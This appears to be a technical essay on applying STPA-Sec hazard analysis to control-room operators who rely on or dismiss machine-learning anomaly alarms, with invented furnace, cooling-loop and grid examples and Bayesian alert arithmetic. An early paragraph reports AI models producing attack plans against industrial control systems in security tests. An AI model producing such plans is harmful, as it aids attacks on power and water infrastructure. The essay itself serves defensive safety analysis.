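# Control-room operators' reliance on machine-learning alarms in STPA-Sec loss scenarios

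## What STPA-Sec analyses and where operators and learned alarms come in

STPA-Sec is a method for finding how an attacker could drive a system, such as a power station or a regional grid, into a state that ends in injury, damage or a blackout. It extends STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, to security. The analyst starts with the unacceptable outcomes and works backwards through the software, valves, supervisors and control-room operators that control the process. Operators matter to the analysis because they give commands based on what they believe about the plant, and much of what they believe comes from alarms. Some alarms now come from machine-learning software that flags unusual readings. An operator can err by assuming that nothing is wrong when the software raises no alarm, or by dismissing the alarms it does raise.

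Attacks on plants and grids are a present concern. In tests by the security company Frenos, three of ten AI models built attack plans against industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The tests were planning exercises and did not involve breaking into a working plant.

### Accidents and attacks as failures of control

Older hazard analysis treats an accident as a chain of failures. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the main working guide to the method, gives the example of a tank in which moisture corrodes the metal and the weakened wall bursts under pressure. An engineer prevents the accident by breaking the chain with a barrier or a stronger part. Leveson and Thomas object that many losses involve no broken part. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs, the leg sensors gave a spurious signal. Engineers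 knew this would happen, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software registered a touchdown and cut the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the accident theory behind STPA, treats safety as a control problem. A system has constraints, for instance that a furnace must stay below some temperature. Controllers, human or machine, enforce these constraints by giving commands and reading feedback, and a loss happens when the enforcement is inadequate. A broken pump is one of many things that can make it inadequate.

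The analysis does not depend on whether anyone meant harm. A controller with a false reading of cooling-water flow will give the same wrong command whether a technician miscalibrated the meter or an intruder altered the number. Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec on this basis in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. They shifted attention from threats as the immediate cause of a loss to the structure that let the system become vulnerable, and they restated the case in 2014 for a general computing readership. Khan (2019) makes the same point more bluntly in *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems*, saying that the analysis starts by assuming an intruder has already got in.

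Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, object that an analysis that ignores the attacker's intentions also discards information about which weaknesses an attacker would probably use. They would add attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal down into steps. Ranking scenarios does need something like this, but the discarded information seems to matter little for the narrower question of what an operator wrongly believes and which safeguard was missing.

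Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found all the causes that traditional techniques found, and many more, in every comparison. The claim warrants some caution because they developed the method and their *Handbook* refers readers to workshop presentations for the details. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says the nuclear industry has used the method since about 2011.

### The four steps, on a blast furnace

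Altawairqi and Maarek work through the first three steps on a simplified steel mill. They modelled it on a German steel mill where, according to a 2014 government report, attackers got in through a phishing email, reached the production network and made the blast furnace impossible to stop. In their model, a computer controls the hot-air valve that heats the furnace and the pumps that cool it. An operator monitors temperature, pressure and water level on a dashboard, and in an emergency can call for water from a backup tank or stop the hot blast.

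A loss is an outcome the analysis aims to prevent, here death or injury and a halt in production. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions, such as an overheated furnace. Inverting that hazard gives the constraint that the temperature must not exceed 2,000°C. Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to describe the whole system, so "operator is distracted" does not qualify. By the same rule, "the detector misses the attack" is only one possible cause of overheating, and an analyst who lists it as a hazard will tend to overlook other causes.

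The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls the process, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller has a process model, which is its internal representation of the process it controls. An arrow shows only that a channel exists; the analyst does not assume that the operator will obey an instruction or that a reading will be true. Machine-learning software that only raises alerts sits on the feedback side, between the sensors and the operator. If a site connects it directly to a trip that stops the furnace, it becomes a controller, and the analyst must also analyse its commands.

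An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or holds it for the wrong length of time. Altawairqi and Maarek list ten, including the computer opening the hot air while the water pump is closed. The wording needs care. Their first entry concerns a failure to open the cooling water, but the constraint they derive from it forbids opening the water instead of requiring it.

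All ten entries are for the computer, even though the operator is the one who can stop the blast when the computer goes wrong. The table covers one operator command, where X is a time that the plant's engineers would have to supply.

| How the command is unsafe | The operator's command to stop the hot blast | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Operator does not stop the hot blast while the cooling water has failed | Furnace overheats |
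| Given | Operator stops the hot blast while temperature and cooling are normal | Furnace cannot produce steel |
| Mistimed | Operator stops the hot blast more than X minutes after the cooling water fails | Furnace overheats |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because stopping is a single command | None |

Each entry gives the true state of the furnace and leaves out the operator's beliefs, a rule Leveson and Thomas apply strictly. "Operator does not stop the hot blast because the detector is silent" would be a mistake at this stage, since it combines the action with one of its causes.

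The analysis ends with **loss scenarios**, which describe what leads to an unsafe control action or keeps a safe one from taking effect, as when the operator orders the blast stopped but the valve sticks. Leveson and Thomas trace unsafe control actions to four sources: the controller fails, its decision rule is poor (for a human, the procedure or the training), another controller gives it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong. A process model can go wrong because feedback is false, arrives late, never arrives or was never included in the design, or because the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback.

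At this point the analyst asks, for each piece of feedback and each command, whether an adversary could inject, falsify, block or read it. In one scenario for the furnace, an intruder might alter the flow reading so that the dashboard looks normal, no alert sounds, and the operator does not stop the hot blast when the cooling water fails. The missing safeguard is an indication of flow that reaches the operator by some other route. For a fire sprinkler whose controller acts late on false feedback, Khan similarly recommends providing a fire extinguisher, which works outside the compromised loop, and making sure that somebody maintains it.

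Writing scenarios is the least mechanical step. *STPA Step 4* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly because newcomers get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

### What the security versions add, and what they leave out

As documented, STPA-Sec adds very little to STPA. Leveson and Thomas say that the control structure and the unsafe control actions are derived the same way for safety and for security, and that the adversary is one more possible cause to consider. Altawairqi and Maarek see this as a weakness because STPA-Sec does not separate deliberate scenarios from accidental ones.

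Friedberg and colleagues published a second extension, STPA-SafeSec, in 2016. It adds a layer of physical components under the control loops so that the analyst can see where an attack could enter. It also adds causes related to integrity (someone changes the data) and availability (the data does not arrive), and it maps safety and security constraints together to reveal conflicts between them. Shin, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Application of STPA-SafeSec for a cyber-attack impact analysis of NPPs*, used it with a test-bed of a nuclear plant's condensate water system. In a control room, the component layer would also show whether the dashboard, the ordinary alarms and the machine-learning alerts all draw on the same sensors and network, though this is an inference from the method and not a published result. If they do, an operator who finds all three reassuring may well treat them as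 independent evidence when they share the same source.

Both methods can include operators, but the worked examples tend to leave them out. Khan applies all four steps to a gas turbine in MIT's campus power plant, and the scenarios concern the turbine controller and its automatic protection. In one scenario, an intruder has changed the protection system's limits. This resembles Triton, malware that attackers used against safety controllers at a Saudi industrial site. Triton became public in 2017, before Khan's analysis, so the resemblance illustrates the method but does not test it.

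The closest published work to this problem is *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure* by Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026). They argue that safety methods often simplify human performance or assume it is stable, and they extend STPA-Sec with conditions that make performance vary, such as workload, fatigue and time pressure. In their example, an operator faces many simultaneous alarms during a suspected intrusion, with operational and security alerts shown in the same format. The operator misjudges which alarms matter and starts the incident response too late. The framework is a proof of concept with no data from real operators, and it does not address cases with too few alarms.

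*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components. Most concern vehicles and robots, and none of the systems listed is a power plant or grid. The survey's main criticism is that nearly all the papers model only the system in operation, although the cause of a machine-learning failure may lie in the choice of data or in the training. The control structure for a control room should therefore also include the engineers who select the recordings and set the alert level.

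No published STPA-Sec study appears to focus on operators' trust in learned alarms. Connecting these topics requires combining existing work on them with research on how people respond to alarms in general.

### How readings become an alert

A fixed-limit alarm compares a single reading with a set number and sounds, for example, when the furnace passes 1,950°C. An engineer chose that number for a physical reason, and a procedure can specify how the operator should respond to the alarm.

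A learned detector is a model fitted to recorded operating data that flags readings unlike those it was fitted to. In one common design the model predicts each reading from the other readings and from the recent past. On the furnace it would capture how much water normally flows at a given pump speed, and how quickly the temperature follows the hot-air valve. In operation the software compares each new reading with its prediction and combines the differences into a single score. A simple version is

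$$s = \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - \hat{x}_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the reading from sensor $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ is the predicted reading and $\sigma_i$ is the usual size of the prediction error when the plant runs normally. The software raises an alert when $s$ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose, for example, that the model predicts a flow of 100 litres a second, with a usual error of 2, and a temperature of 1,800°C, with a usual error of 10. The sensors read 94 and 1,820. The flow is three usual errors below its prediction and the temperature is two above, so squaring and adding these gives a score of 9 + 4 = 13. With a threshold of 12, the operator gets an alert, although the temperature is far from its fixed limit. With a threshold of 15, the operator gets no alert, even though the furnace is in the same state. Somebody chose the threshold based on how many alerts the control room could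 tolerate.

A learned detector can pick up an odd combination of readings while each one is still within its limits, but its alerts are less specific than those of a conventional alarm. A temperature alarm means that the furnace is hot, provided the sensor reading is correct. An alert from a learned detector means that the plant's readings do not resemble the recordings, which could be the result of an attack, a new grade of ore or a replacement pump. Silence means that the readings do resemble the recordings, which may also be true when someone has falsified them. A fixed limit stays the same until someone changes it, whereas the meaning of a learned detector's alerts and silence gradually shifts as the plant changes, because the detector still compares new readings with last year's.

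Designers can give the operator guidance as well as an alert. NEUP's *Support for Reactor Operators in Case of Cyber-Security Threats*, a project report from the US Department of Energy's university programme in nuclear energy, describes an interface that keeps the usual control-room display and adds two panels beside it. One indicates cyber-attacks or safety events, and the other guides the operator's response.

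### Compliance and reliance

Compliance with such a detector means acting on its alerts, while reliance means taking the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. An operator may do one without the other. For example, an operator who has learned to ignore a detector's alerts may still feel reassured when there are none. The phrase "trusting the system" covers both behaviors, which is a good reason to avoid it in a hazard analysis.

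Noisy and silent detectors can each lead to the first entry in the table above, where the operator does not stop the hot blast when the cooling water has failed. With a noisy detector, whose alerts are mostly false or need no action, the operator receives the alert but dismisses it. In Leveson and Thomas's terms, the controller has received correct feedback and ignored it. A silent detector raises no alert while the process is under attack or in a hazardous state, so an operator who relies on it sees no reason to check. Leveson and Thomas warn that a controller may assume a default value when feedback is missing, as it is here, and an operator could easily assume that all is well. Their warning fits learned detectors, although they were not writing about them.

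The remedies can also conflict. Lowering the threshold from 15 to 12 in the example above would make the detector alert in some cases where it now stays silent, which helps an operator who takes silence to mean that nothing is wrong. It would also produce more false alerts, giving the operator more practice in dismissing them. An analyst who recorded only one cause, "operator misplaces trust in detector", could not tell whether the change made the furnace safer.

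The two failures also leave different traces in the alarm log. When an operator dismisses an alert, the log shows the alert with no action after it, so a supervisor can count such cases. But if an operator relies on a silent detector that has missed a problem, the log is empty, just as it would be if there were no problem.

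## Describing what the operator sees, believes and can do

An empty alarm log does not show why an operator did nothing. To work out the possible reasons in advance, the analyst describes the operator as a controller like any other. Simone, Nakhal Akel and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking in Systems, Sifting Through Simulations*, give a compact formula for a controller:

$$CA(t) = C\big(PM(FB(t))\big)$$

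Here $FB(t)$ is the feedback at time $t$, $PM$ is the process model after that feedback has updated it, and $C$ is the rule that turns the process model into a command, $CA(t)$. VTT, a Finnish research institute, calls a human controller's process model a mental model. In the formula, feedback affects the command only by changing what the controller believes, so if the operator takes a true reading for a sensor fault, the command is the same as if the reading had never arrived.

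Unlike most automatic controllers, an operator can also look for more feedback. People tend to do this once they start to doubt what they believe. An operator who is wrongly sure that all is well has no reason to check, and so doesn't see the reading that would correct the belief.

### An invented cooling loop

The power station in this example and its numbers are invented. It has one generator, cooled by a loop of water. An automatic flow controller reads a flow sensor and adjusts the pump to hold the flow at 100 litres a second. One operator is on shift. The dashboard shows the flow, the pump speed, and the water temperature before and after the generator. The operator can shut the generator down from the control room, switch the pump to manual and choose its speed, or return the pump to automatic control.

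A learned detector takes the same four readings from the same network and scores them every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. When a score passes the threshold, a message appears on the operator's alarm list, but the detector cannot issue commands.

The pipe beside the pump also has a mechanical flow gauge that is not connected to the network. Nobody can read it from the control room. The walk there and back takes four minutes, during which nobody is watching the dashboard. If the flow stops, the generator overheats in ten minutes.

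The analysis covers two hazards. One is that the generator may overheat, which could injure someone or wreck the machine. The other is that the station may supply no power when it could safely run, which in the worst case contributes to a blackout.

| Command | How it is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the generator | Withheld | Operator does not shut down the generator while cooling flow is lost | Generator overheats |
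| Shut down the generator | Given | Operator shuts down the generator while flow and temperature are normal | No power although the station could run |
| Shut down the generator | Mistimed | Operator shuts down the generator more than ten minutes after flow is lost | Generator overheats |
| Switch the pump to manual | Withheld | Operator leaves the pump on automatic while the controller is holding the flow too low | Generator overheats |
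| Switch the pump to manual | Given | Operator switches to manual and sets too low a speed while automatic control is working | Generator overheats |
| Switch the pump to manual | Held too long | Operator leaves the pump at a fixed speed after the generator's output has outgrown it | Generator overheats |
| Return the pump to automatic | Given | Operator restores automatic control while the flow sensor still reads too high | Generator overheats |

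An analyst focused on attacks can easily overlook the needless shutdown in the second row. If it is left out, a procedure that requires the operator to shut down on every alert will look safe, because the analysis lists no harm from shutting down needlessly. The last row describes a mistake that a conscientious operator could make. The operator has rightly taken over the pump and, once the readings settle, hands control back, which seems like good practice. But the controller then registers a flow that is too high and slows the pump again.

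An operator's failure to read the local gauge belongs in the loss scenarios, as a reason why a false belief persisted. It does not appear in the table because reading a gauge is not a command to the process.

### Six beliefs and the feedback that updates them

When a control room uses a machine-learning detector, the operator's process model has to include beliefs about the detector as well as the water.

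| Belief to record | A way it could be wrong | Feedback that updates it |
|---|---|---|
| State of the process | "Water is flowing normally" | Dashboard, ordinary alarms, local gauge |
| Whether the sensors are honest | "The flow reading is true" | Comparison with the local gauge, calibration records |
| What the detector covers | "It would catch any loss of flow" | Training, documentation, notices of changes to the detector |
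| Whether the detector is working | "It is still scoring" | Time of the latest score, if the display shows it |
| How often the detector is wrong | "Its alerts are always false" or "It never misses anything" | Findings from past alerts and from incidents with no alert |
| Whether an attack is plausible | "Nobody would attack a station this small" | Security briefings, warnings from other sites, shift handover |

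This list is inferred from the general method, not taken from a published STPA-Sec study. It is mainly useful for finding beliefs that have no working feedback. Readings update the first belief every few seconds, but training may be the only thing that updates the belief about coverage. If an engineer removes a faulty temperature sensor from the detector's inputs to stop false alerts and nobody tells the operator, the operator will keep relying on coverage that no longer exists.

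When the detector raises a false alert, the operator goes to look, finds nothing wrong and remembers the wasted trip. The operator learns of a miss only if the generator is damaged or someone investigates later. After ten years on the job, an operator may therefore have a good idea of how often alerts are false but almost none of how often the detector misses something.

Many displays could make it hard to tell whether the detector is working, because the alarm list is blank both when the detector has stopped and when it has found nothing. In the cooling loop, the operator could tell from the time of the latest score, since a score more than a minute old means that something has failed.

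The crash of Asiana flight 214 is a well-documented case of the same confusion in aviation. Thomas (2018) analyses it in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*. The pilot commanded the nose up at low airspeed with the engines at idle. He expected the autothrottle, which controls engine power, to add thrust automatically, but it was in a mode that prevented this. Thomas recommends clearly indicating when the autothrottle's low-speed protection is available.

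In later training slides, Thomas (2020) sets false beliefs like these beside the feedback that should have corrected them. The pilot believed that both flight directors (displays that guide the pilot's steering) were off, but had no indication of the setting on the other pilot's side. This comparison shows the analyst where a display lacks information. It also discourages the analyst from settling for the finding that the pilot was "overconfident", which gives a designer nothing to change.

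If each of the six beliefs can be right, wrong or unsettled, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Working through them all is impractical, and Thomas likewise rejects brute force for handling the complexity of a cockpit. It is more practical to start with one unsafe control action and ask which beliefs would make it look sensible.

### Working back from an action to a belief

France (2017) developed a procedure for describing what the operator sees, believes and can do in *Engineering for Humans*, a master's thesis at MIT. Analysts using standard STPA already consider how conditions in the system lead people into error, but France argues that the method gives little guidance on why people behave as they do. The extension is meant to show why an unsafe action may have seemed appropriate to the person at the time, and to give engineers and human-factors specialists a common diagram to discuss.

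The diagram divides the human controller into three parts: how the person updates beliefs, what the person believes, and how the person chooses an action. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) apply it to a self-parking car in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, a collaboration between General Motors and MIT on which France also worked. They begin with an unsafe control action in which the driver does not brake when the parking computer fails to react to an obstacle. They then list what the driver needs to know: whether the system is on, whether it is reacting properly and whether something is in the car's path.

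The driver may hold three types of false belief: about the state of the process (the driver thinks the system is on when it has switched off), about its behaviour (the driver expects the car to brake by itself) or about the environment (the driver thinks the way is clear). For each one, the analyst asks how the driver came to hold it. The driver may not have noticed that the system switched itself off, or may have noticed but not understood what the change meant. These causes need different remedies, since a louder chime helps only a driver who didn't notice.

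A driver may also fail to brake even when all of their beliefs are correct. Green and colleagues suggest that the driver may not know that the brake works during automatic parking, may try to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for the car to react. They also tell the analyst to consider the driver's other goals. An analyst who looked only for false beliefs would miss all of these explanations.

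A comparison of four parking systems, from one that only steers to one that also watches for obstacles, gives some reason to keep the human in the analysis as automation grows. The number of unsafe control actions identified for the computer rose from 5 to 28, while the number for the driver changed little, with totals of 42, 41, 38 and 44. These counts do not measure how often drivers would make each mistake.

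In one example, the flow sensor in the cooling loop reads too high, so the controller slows the pump and real flow nearly stops. The dashboard still shows 100 litres a second. The detector raises an alert because the pump speed does not fit the reported flow, but the operator does not shut the generator down.

The analyst starts with how the operator updates beliefs, and asks whether the operator saw the message among the others on the list. An operator who did may have taken "abnormal flow reading" to mean a worn-out sensor, which is a fair reading of those words. The operator may believe that water is flowing (state), that the automatic controller will correct any shortfall (behaviour), or that nobody would interfere with a small station (environment). An operator who does suspect that the flow has stopped may think that only a manager can order a shutdown, may try the pump in manual first,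 or may wait to see if the alert clears, though waiting for four more scores uses up two of the ten minutes.

A new display could help an operator who misread the message, but it would not help one who thinks that shutting down requires a manager's permission.

Green and colleagues also distinguish between a driver who believes there is a pedestrian, one who believes there isn't, and one who knows that they don't know, which may prompt them to check. An alert from a learned detector can move an operator from "the flow is normal" to "I don't know whether the flow is normal". That gives the operator a reason to walk to the gauge, even though the alert alone seldom gives enough information to justify shutting down a power station. The walk takes four of the ten minutes, so the operator has to start doubting early.

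How far the extension applies to a control room is a matter of judgement. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, a conference paper with the same title as the thesis, also applied it to the pilots' attempts to recover from a stall in the Air France 447 accident. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) notes that the approach puts the human at the top of the control structure, which suits supervision. A control-room operator is a supervisor in this sense, but a detector only raises alerts, whereas a parking computer moves the car. So while a driver might dangerously assume that the computer will brake, an operator might dangerously assume that any problem would have triggered an alert.

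Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, warns that analysts without much human-factors expertise may miss critical interactions, and offers a process to help them find scenarios. Harrington's case study is about over-the-counter medical tests, so it provides no direct evidence about control rooms.

### The same operator on a grid

In another invented example, a transmission operator keeps the lines of a regional grid within their limits. To relieve an overloaded line, the operator can disconnect some customers or order power stations to change their output. Protective relays open a line automatically if its current is too high, and a learned detector scores measurements from the substations.

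The unsafe control actions have the same form as before. The operator may fail to relieve an overloaded line, or may act only after the relays have opened it and its load has shifted to the neighbouring lines. The operator may also disconnect customers while every line is within its limits, which corresponds to the needless shutdown. Leaving customers disconnected after an overload has passed is an error of duration.

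All six beliefs carry over, but some are harder to check. The state of the process now spans hundreds of places, so the operator needs to know which substations the detector covers. There is no gauge within walking distance, so the nearest substitute is to phone the substation, where there may be nobody to answer at night.

### Operators in published analyses

The fullest STPA-Sec treatments of plant operators come from Khan and Madnick at MIT, who call their version of the method Cybersafety. *Cybersafety* covers the generator and electrical distribution of an industrial site. It gives the operator a mental model of the plant's processes that is more abstract than the models in the automatic controllers. In one scenario, false feedback convinces the operator that the generator's voltage regulator has broken down, so the operator permits a manual override, which the attacker then uses. The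 missing safeguard is a voltage reading that reaches the operator by an independent route. Management pressure to keep the plant running also encourages the operator to fix the problem without calling an engineer.

This operator causes harm by losing trust in equipment that works. An attacker may gain just as much from such misplaced distrust as from the excessive trust that discussions of automation often focus on.

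The study also shows where an operator cannot be the main safeguard. Khan and Madnick report that some voltage faults can damage a generator in about 12 seconds. They recommend a protective relay costing roughly $6,000 for a generator worth about $11 million. If a detector scores every 30 seconds, the damage could be done before the next score, let alone before anyone reads an alert. The analyst should compare the time to damage with the time needed to detect the fault and respond before writing any constraint that begins "the operator shall".

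*Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems* (Khan and Madnick, 2020) analyzes a plant that supplies chilled water. Some compressor speeds cause damaging vibration, and in one scenario an attacker overrides the operator's speed settings while the only display shows false values. Khan and Madnick recommend adding a separate speed readout with a camera pointed at it and keeping a paper list of the dangerous speeds in the control room. If the two readings disagree, the operator must shut the machine down.

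The advice to shut down when there is a disagreement is sensible, but the analysis behind it has a gap. The paper tabulates eight process-model variables for the automatic chiller controller and none for the operator, although the scenario depends on what the operator believes. It also doesn't examine the recommended shutdown. A faulty camera or a misread dial would also produce a disagreement, and shutting down would then cause a needless loss of cooling.

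Khan and Madnick give the operator more attention in *Protecting Chiller Systems from Cyberattack Using a Systems Thinking Approach* (2022). They assign the operator both safety and security duties, including reporting odd behaviour to engineers. Their partial list of unsafe actions includes failing to shut equipment down in hazardous conditions, bypassing safety functions and leaving a controller in manual for too long. It does not include needless shutdown.

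One scenario in that paper resembles reliance on a detector that has raised no alarm. An operator downloads a malicious file to the control system, believing that the company's IT controls would have blocked anything dangerous. The operator treats the absence of a block as evidence of safety, but the IT department does not regularly patch the plant's equipment, so the safeguard covers less than the operator believes.

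Simone and colleagues analyse a hypothetical plant that makes drinking water from seawater. Their control structure places human controllers above the automatic ones, but the analysis then narrows to the automatic command that sets the speed of a high-pressure pump. In one simulated attack, old quality readings replace the current ones, so poor water appears fit to drink and enters the supply. The simulation has no operator who might notice or miss other signs of a problem, so it provides little evidence of how the control room would respond.

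None of these four analyses describes a learned detector as part of the operator's feedback. The chiller and generator plants do have an energy-management service, which in the chiller plant uses predictive analytics to recommend economical settings. An operator could trust its advice too much, but a missing recommendation does not reassure anyone that the plant is safe. The 2022 chiller paper also recommends intrusion detection at the field-device level as a remedy, but does not discuss how the operator would interpret the alerts.

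### When performance changes during a shift

In the formula at the start of this section, the rule and the way of updating beliefs are fixed, but in a person both change with tiredness and workload. Thron and colleagues base their criticism of STPA-Sec on this difference.

The criticism is partly fair. Khan and Madnick mention management pressure and night shifts with little oversight, so the method can include such factors. But these appear as notes on particular scenarios, and the method does not require an analyst to look for them under every unsafe control action.

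Thron and colleagues propose a routine procedure for that search. The analyst breaks the operator's work into tasks, records the conditions that affect each one, and judges which errors those conditions make more likely: a slip, a misapplied rule, or a misjudgement in an unfamiliar situation. The analyst then links each error to an unsafe control action and derives a requirement from it. For example, time pressure may lead an operator to skip the steps for escalating an incident, so the system should escalate automatically when an alert stays unresolved for too long.

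The paper compares normal operation, operation during a cyber incident, and operation after the incident has dragged on, rather than estimating probabilities. This seems reasonable, given how little data there is on operators under attack. For the cooling loop, an analyst would ask why the operator does not shut the generator down in each of the three states. In normal operation, the operator has time to walk to the gauge. During an incident, with twenty alarms on the screen, the operator may feel that leaving the room for four minutes is irresponsible. Late in a long incident, the operator may have checked the gauge several times, found nothing and stopped going.

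Thron and colleagues support the framework only with the alarm-overload example described earlier. Their tables list workload as "moderate" or "high" and error probability as "low" or "high", but these ratings are illustrative, not measured. Nobody has yet shown that analysts who use the framework find more causes, or write better requirements, than analysts who use STPA-Sec alone.

The three states also range only from calm to overload. An analyst of the cooling loop would have to add a state for quiet nights, when workload is low and nothing prompts the operator to check. A silent detector may do the most harm then. In one case study, Khan and Madnick found that night-shift operators had installed films, music and games on the control system to ward off boredom.

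## Calculating what an alert or a silence tells the operator

The operator has a belief about how often the detector is wrong, and an analyst can calculate what that belief should be from three numbers. The prior probability, $p$, is the chance that an attack is under way before anyone looks at the detector. The detection rate, $D$, is the share of abnormal samples (each sample is one set of readings) that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, $F$, is the share of normal samples that it flags.

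### From rates to probabilities

Suppose the detection rate is 0.12, the false-positive rate is 0.001 and the prior probability of an attack is 1%. Out of 100,000 samples, 1,000 fall during an attack and 99,000 do not. The detector flags 120 of the attack samples and 99 of the normal ones, so 120 of its 219 alerts are genuine, or about 55%. It stays silent on 880 attack samples and 98,901 normal ones, so the chance of an attack after a silence is 880 in 99,781, or about 0.88%.

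The same reasoning gives Bayes' theorem for any values:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-D)}{p(1-D) + (1-p)(1-F)}$$

The first formula divides the share of all samples that belong to an attack and raise an alert by the share of all samples that raise an alert. The second formula does the same for silences.

| Prior | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Chance of attack after an alert | Chance of attack after a silence |
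|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.001 | 55% | 0.88% |
| 0.01% | 0.12 | 0.001 | 1.2% | 0.0088% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.001 | 90% | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.001 | 8.3% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.01 | 48% | 0.10% |

With a detection rate of 0.12, a detector's silence is very weak evidence that there is no attack. An operator who put the probability of an attack at 1% beforehand should still put it at nearly 1%. An alert from the same detector is strong evidence of an attack, but if the prior probability was 0.01%, an attack is still unlikely.

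An alert multiplies the odds of an attack by $D/F$, and a silence multiplies them by $(1-D)/(1-F)$. In the first row, these factors are 120 and about 0.88. Because $F$ is small, the second factor depends almost entirely on the detection rate, $D$. Reducing false alerts therefore makes each alert more credible but barely changes what an operator can infer from silence.

The prior is the hardest of the three numbers to justify. A prior of 1% means the station spends more than three and a half days a year under attack, while 0.01% means about 53 minutes. The higher figure might suit the week after a neighbouring site reports an intrusion. Both are assumptions, so the analyst should try several values and see whether the conclusion changes. These probabilities cover only attacks. An alert that has a 1.2% chance of indicating an attack may have a much higher chance of indicating a worn pump, which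 the operator also needs to know about.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies Bayes' theorem to a computer network. It assumes a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the prior probability that a record is intrusive is 2 in 100,000. Even if the software flags every intrusive record, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine when its false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000. The rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms are genuine.

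Axelsson saw no cause for concern about silences, because the chance that there is no intrusion after a silence stays close to 100% whatever the detection rate. This is correct, but the chance is high because intrusions are rare. In this example it was already 99.998% before the detector was running, so an operator with no detector could be almost as confident.

Published rates need checking before they go into the formulas, because papers define them differently. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that some papers use "false alarm rate" for the share of normal samples flagged, others for the share of alerts that are false, and several for the share of attacks missed. "Detection rate" sometimes means the share of alerts that are genuine. For the detector in the first row of the table, that share is 55%, while the detection rate as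 defined here is 12%.

Accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector classifies correctly, is even less useful. The same detector is 99.02% accurate, and a detector that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate.

### From a rate to alarms per day

The cooling-loop detector makes one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives about three false alarms a day, and 1% gives about 29. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) uses this conversion to set an alarm budget, the false-alarm rate that a control room agrees to accept, before measuring detection.

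If the operator walked to the mechanical gauge after each alarm, three false alarms a day would mean about 12 minutes away from the dashboard, and 29 would mean nearly two hours. Each site has to decide which rate is acceptable, and the calculation doesn't show whether operators would keep checking the gauge.

A looser false-positive budget usually lets the detector catch more attacks, but it can make each alert less credible. At a false-positive rate of 1%, $D/F$ cannot exceed 100, even if the detector flags every attack sample. In the first row of the table, $D/F$ is 120, although the detector flags only 12% of attack samples.

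The conversion depends on how many decisions the software really makes:

- One neural detector in Blakely's study gives about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each sample. At the same 0.1% it would raise a false alarm about once a week.
- If the grid operator's software scored 100 substations separately every 30 seconds, 0.1% would mean 288 false alarms a day.
- Alerts may also come in runs. Twenty-nine flagged samples in a row could reach the operator as one alarm lasting a quarter of an hour.

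Erbacher calculates the staffing for a network that receives about 2.9 billion data packets a day. If 0.37% of packets raise false alerts and each analyst can examine 12 alerts an hour, the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. A plant detector makes about a million times fewer decisions, so a control room may be able to handle a false-alert rate that would overwhelm a network's analysts.

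The false-alarm rate also has to stay the same after installation, when the plant may no longer match the recordings engineers used to set the threshold. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, tested five detectors on data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, with thresholds set to flag 1% of normal samples. Four flagged about 80% of normal samples in the later test data, and the fifth flagged 1.3%. On HAI, another industrial testbed, thresholds set to flag 0.5% of normal samples flagged 2.19% under one scoring rule and 0.51% under another, although both rules used the same model's output.

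In the cooling loop, an 80% false-alarm rate would mean about 2,300 alerts a day. Even if the detector flagged every attack sample, an alert would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to only about 1.2%. The analyst should therefore treat the false-alarm budget as a target and calculate with the rate counted in the control room.

### Why repeated silences add little

The detector produces 20 scores in the ten minutes before the generator overheats. Applying the silence formula 20 times, using each answer as the next prior, is valid only if the scores are independent evidence. Each silence would then multiply the odds by 0.88, so 20 of them would lower a 1% prior to 0.08%, and an hour of silence would lower it to about one in 400 million. Two alerts in a row would raise it from 1% to more than 99%.

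This calculation is valid only if each attack sample independently has a 12% chance of raising an alert. Across 100 hour-long attacks, a per-sample detection rate of 0.12 could mean that the detector flags a random 12% of the samples in every attack, so an attack would almost never go an hour without an alert. It could also mean that the detector flags every sample in 12 of the attacks and none in the other 88. In that case, if false alerts also come in long runs, the operator learns almost as much from the first silent sample as from the whole silent hour, so the chance of an attack is still about 0.88% at the end of the hour.

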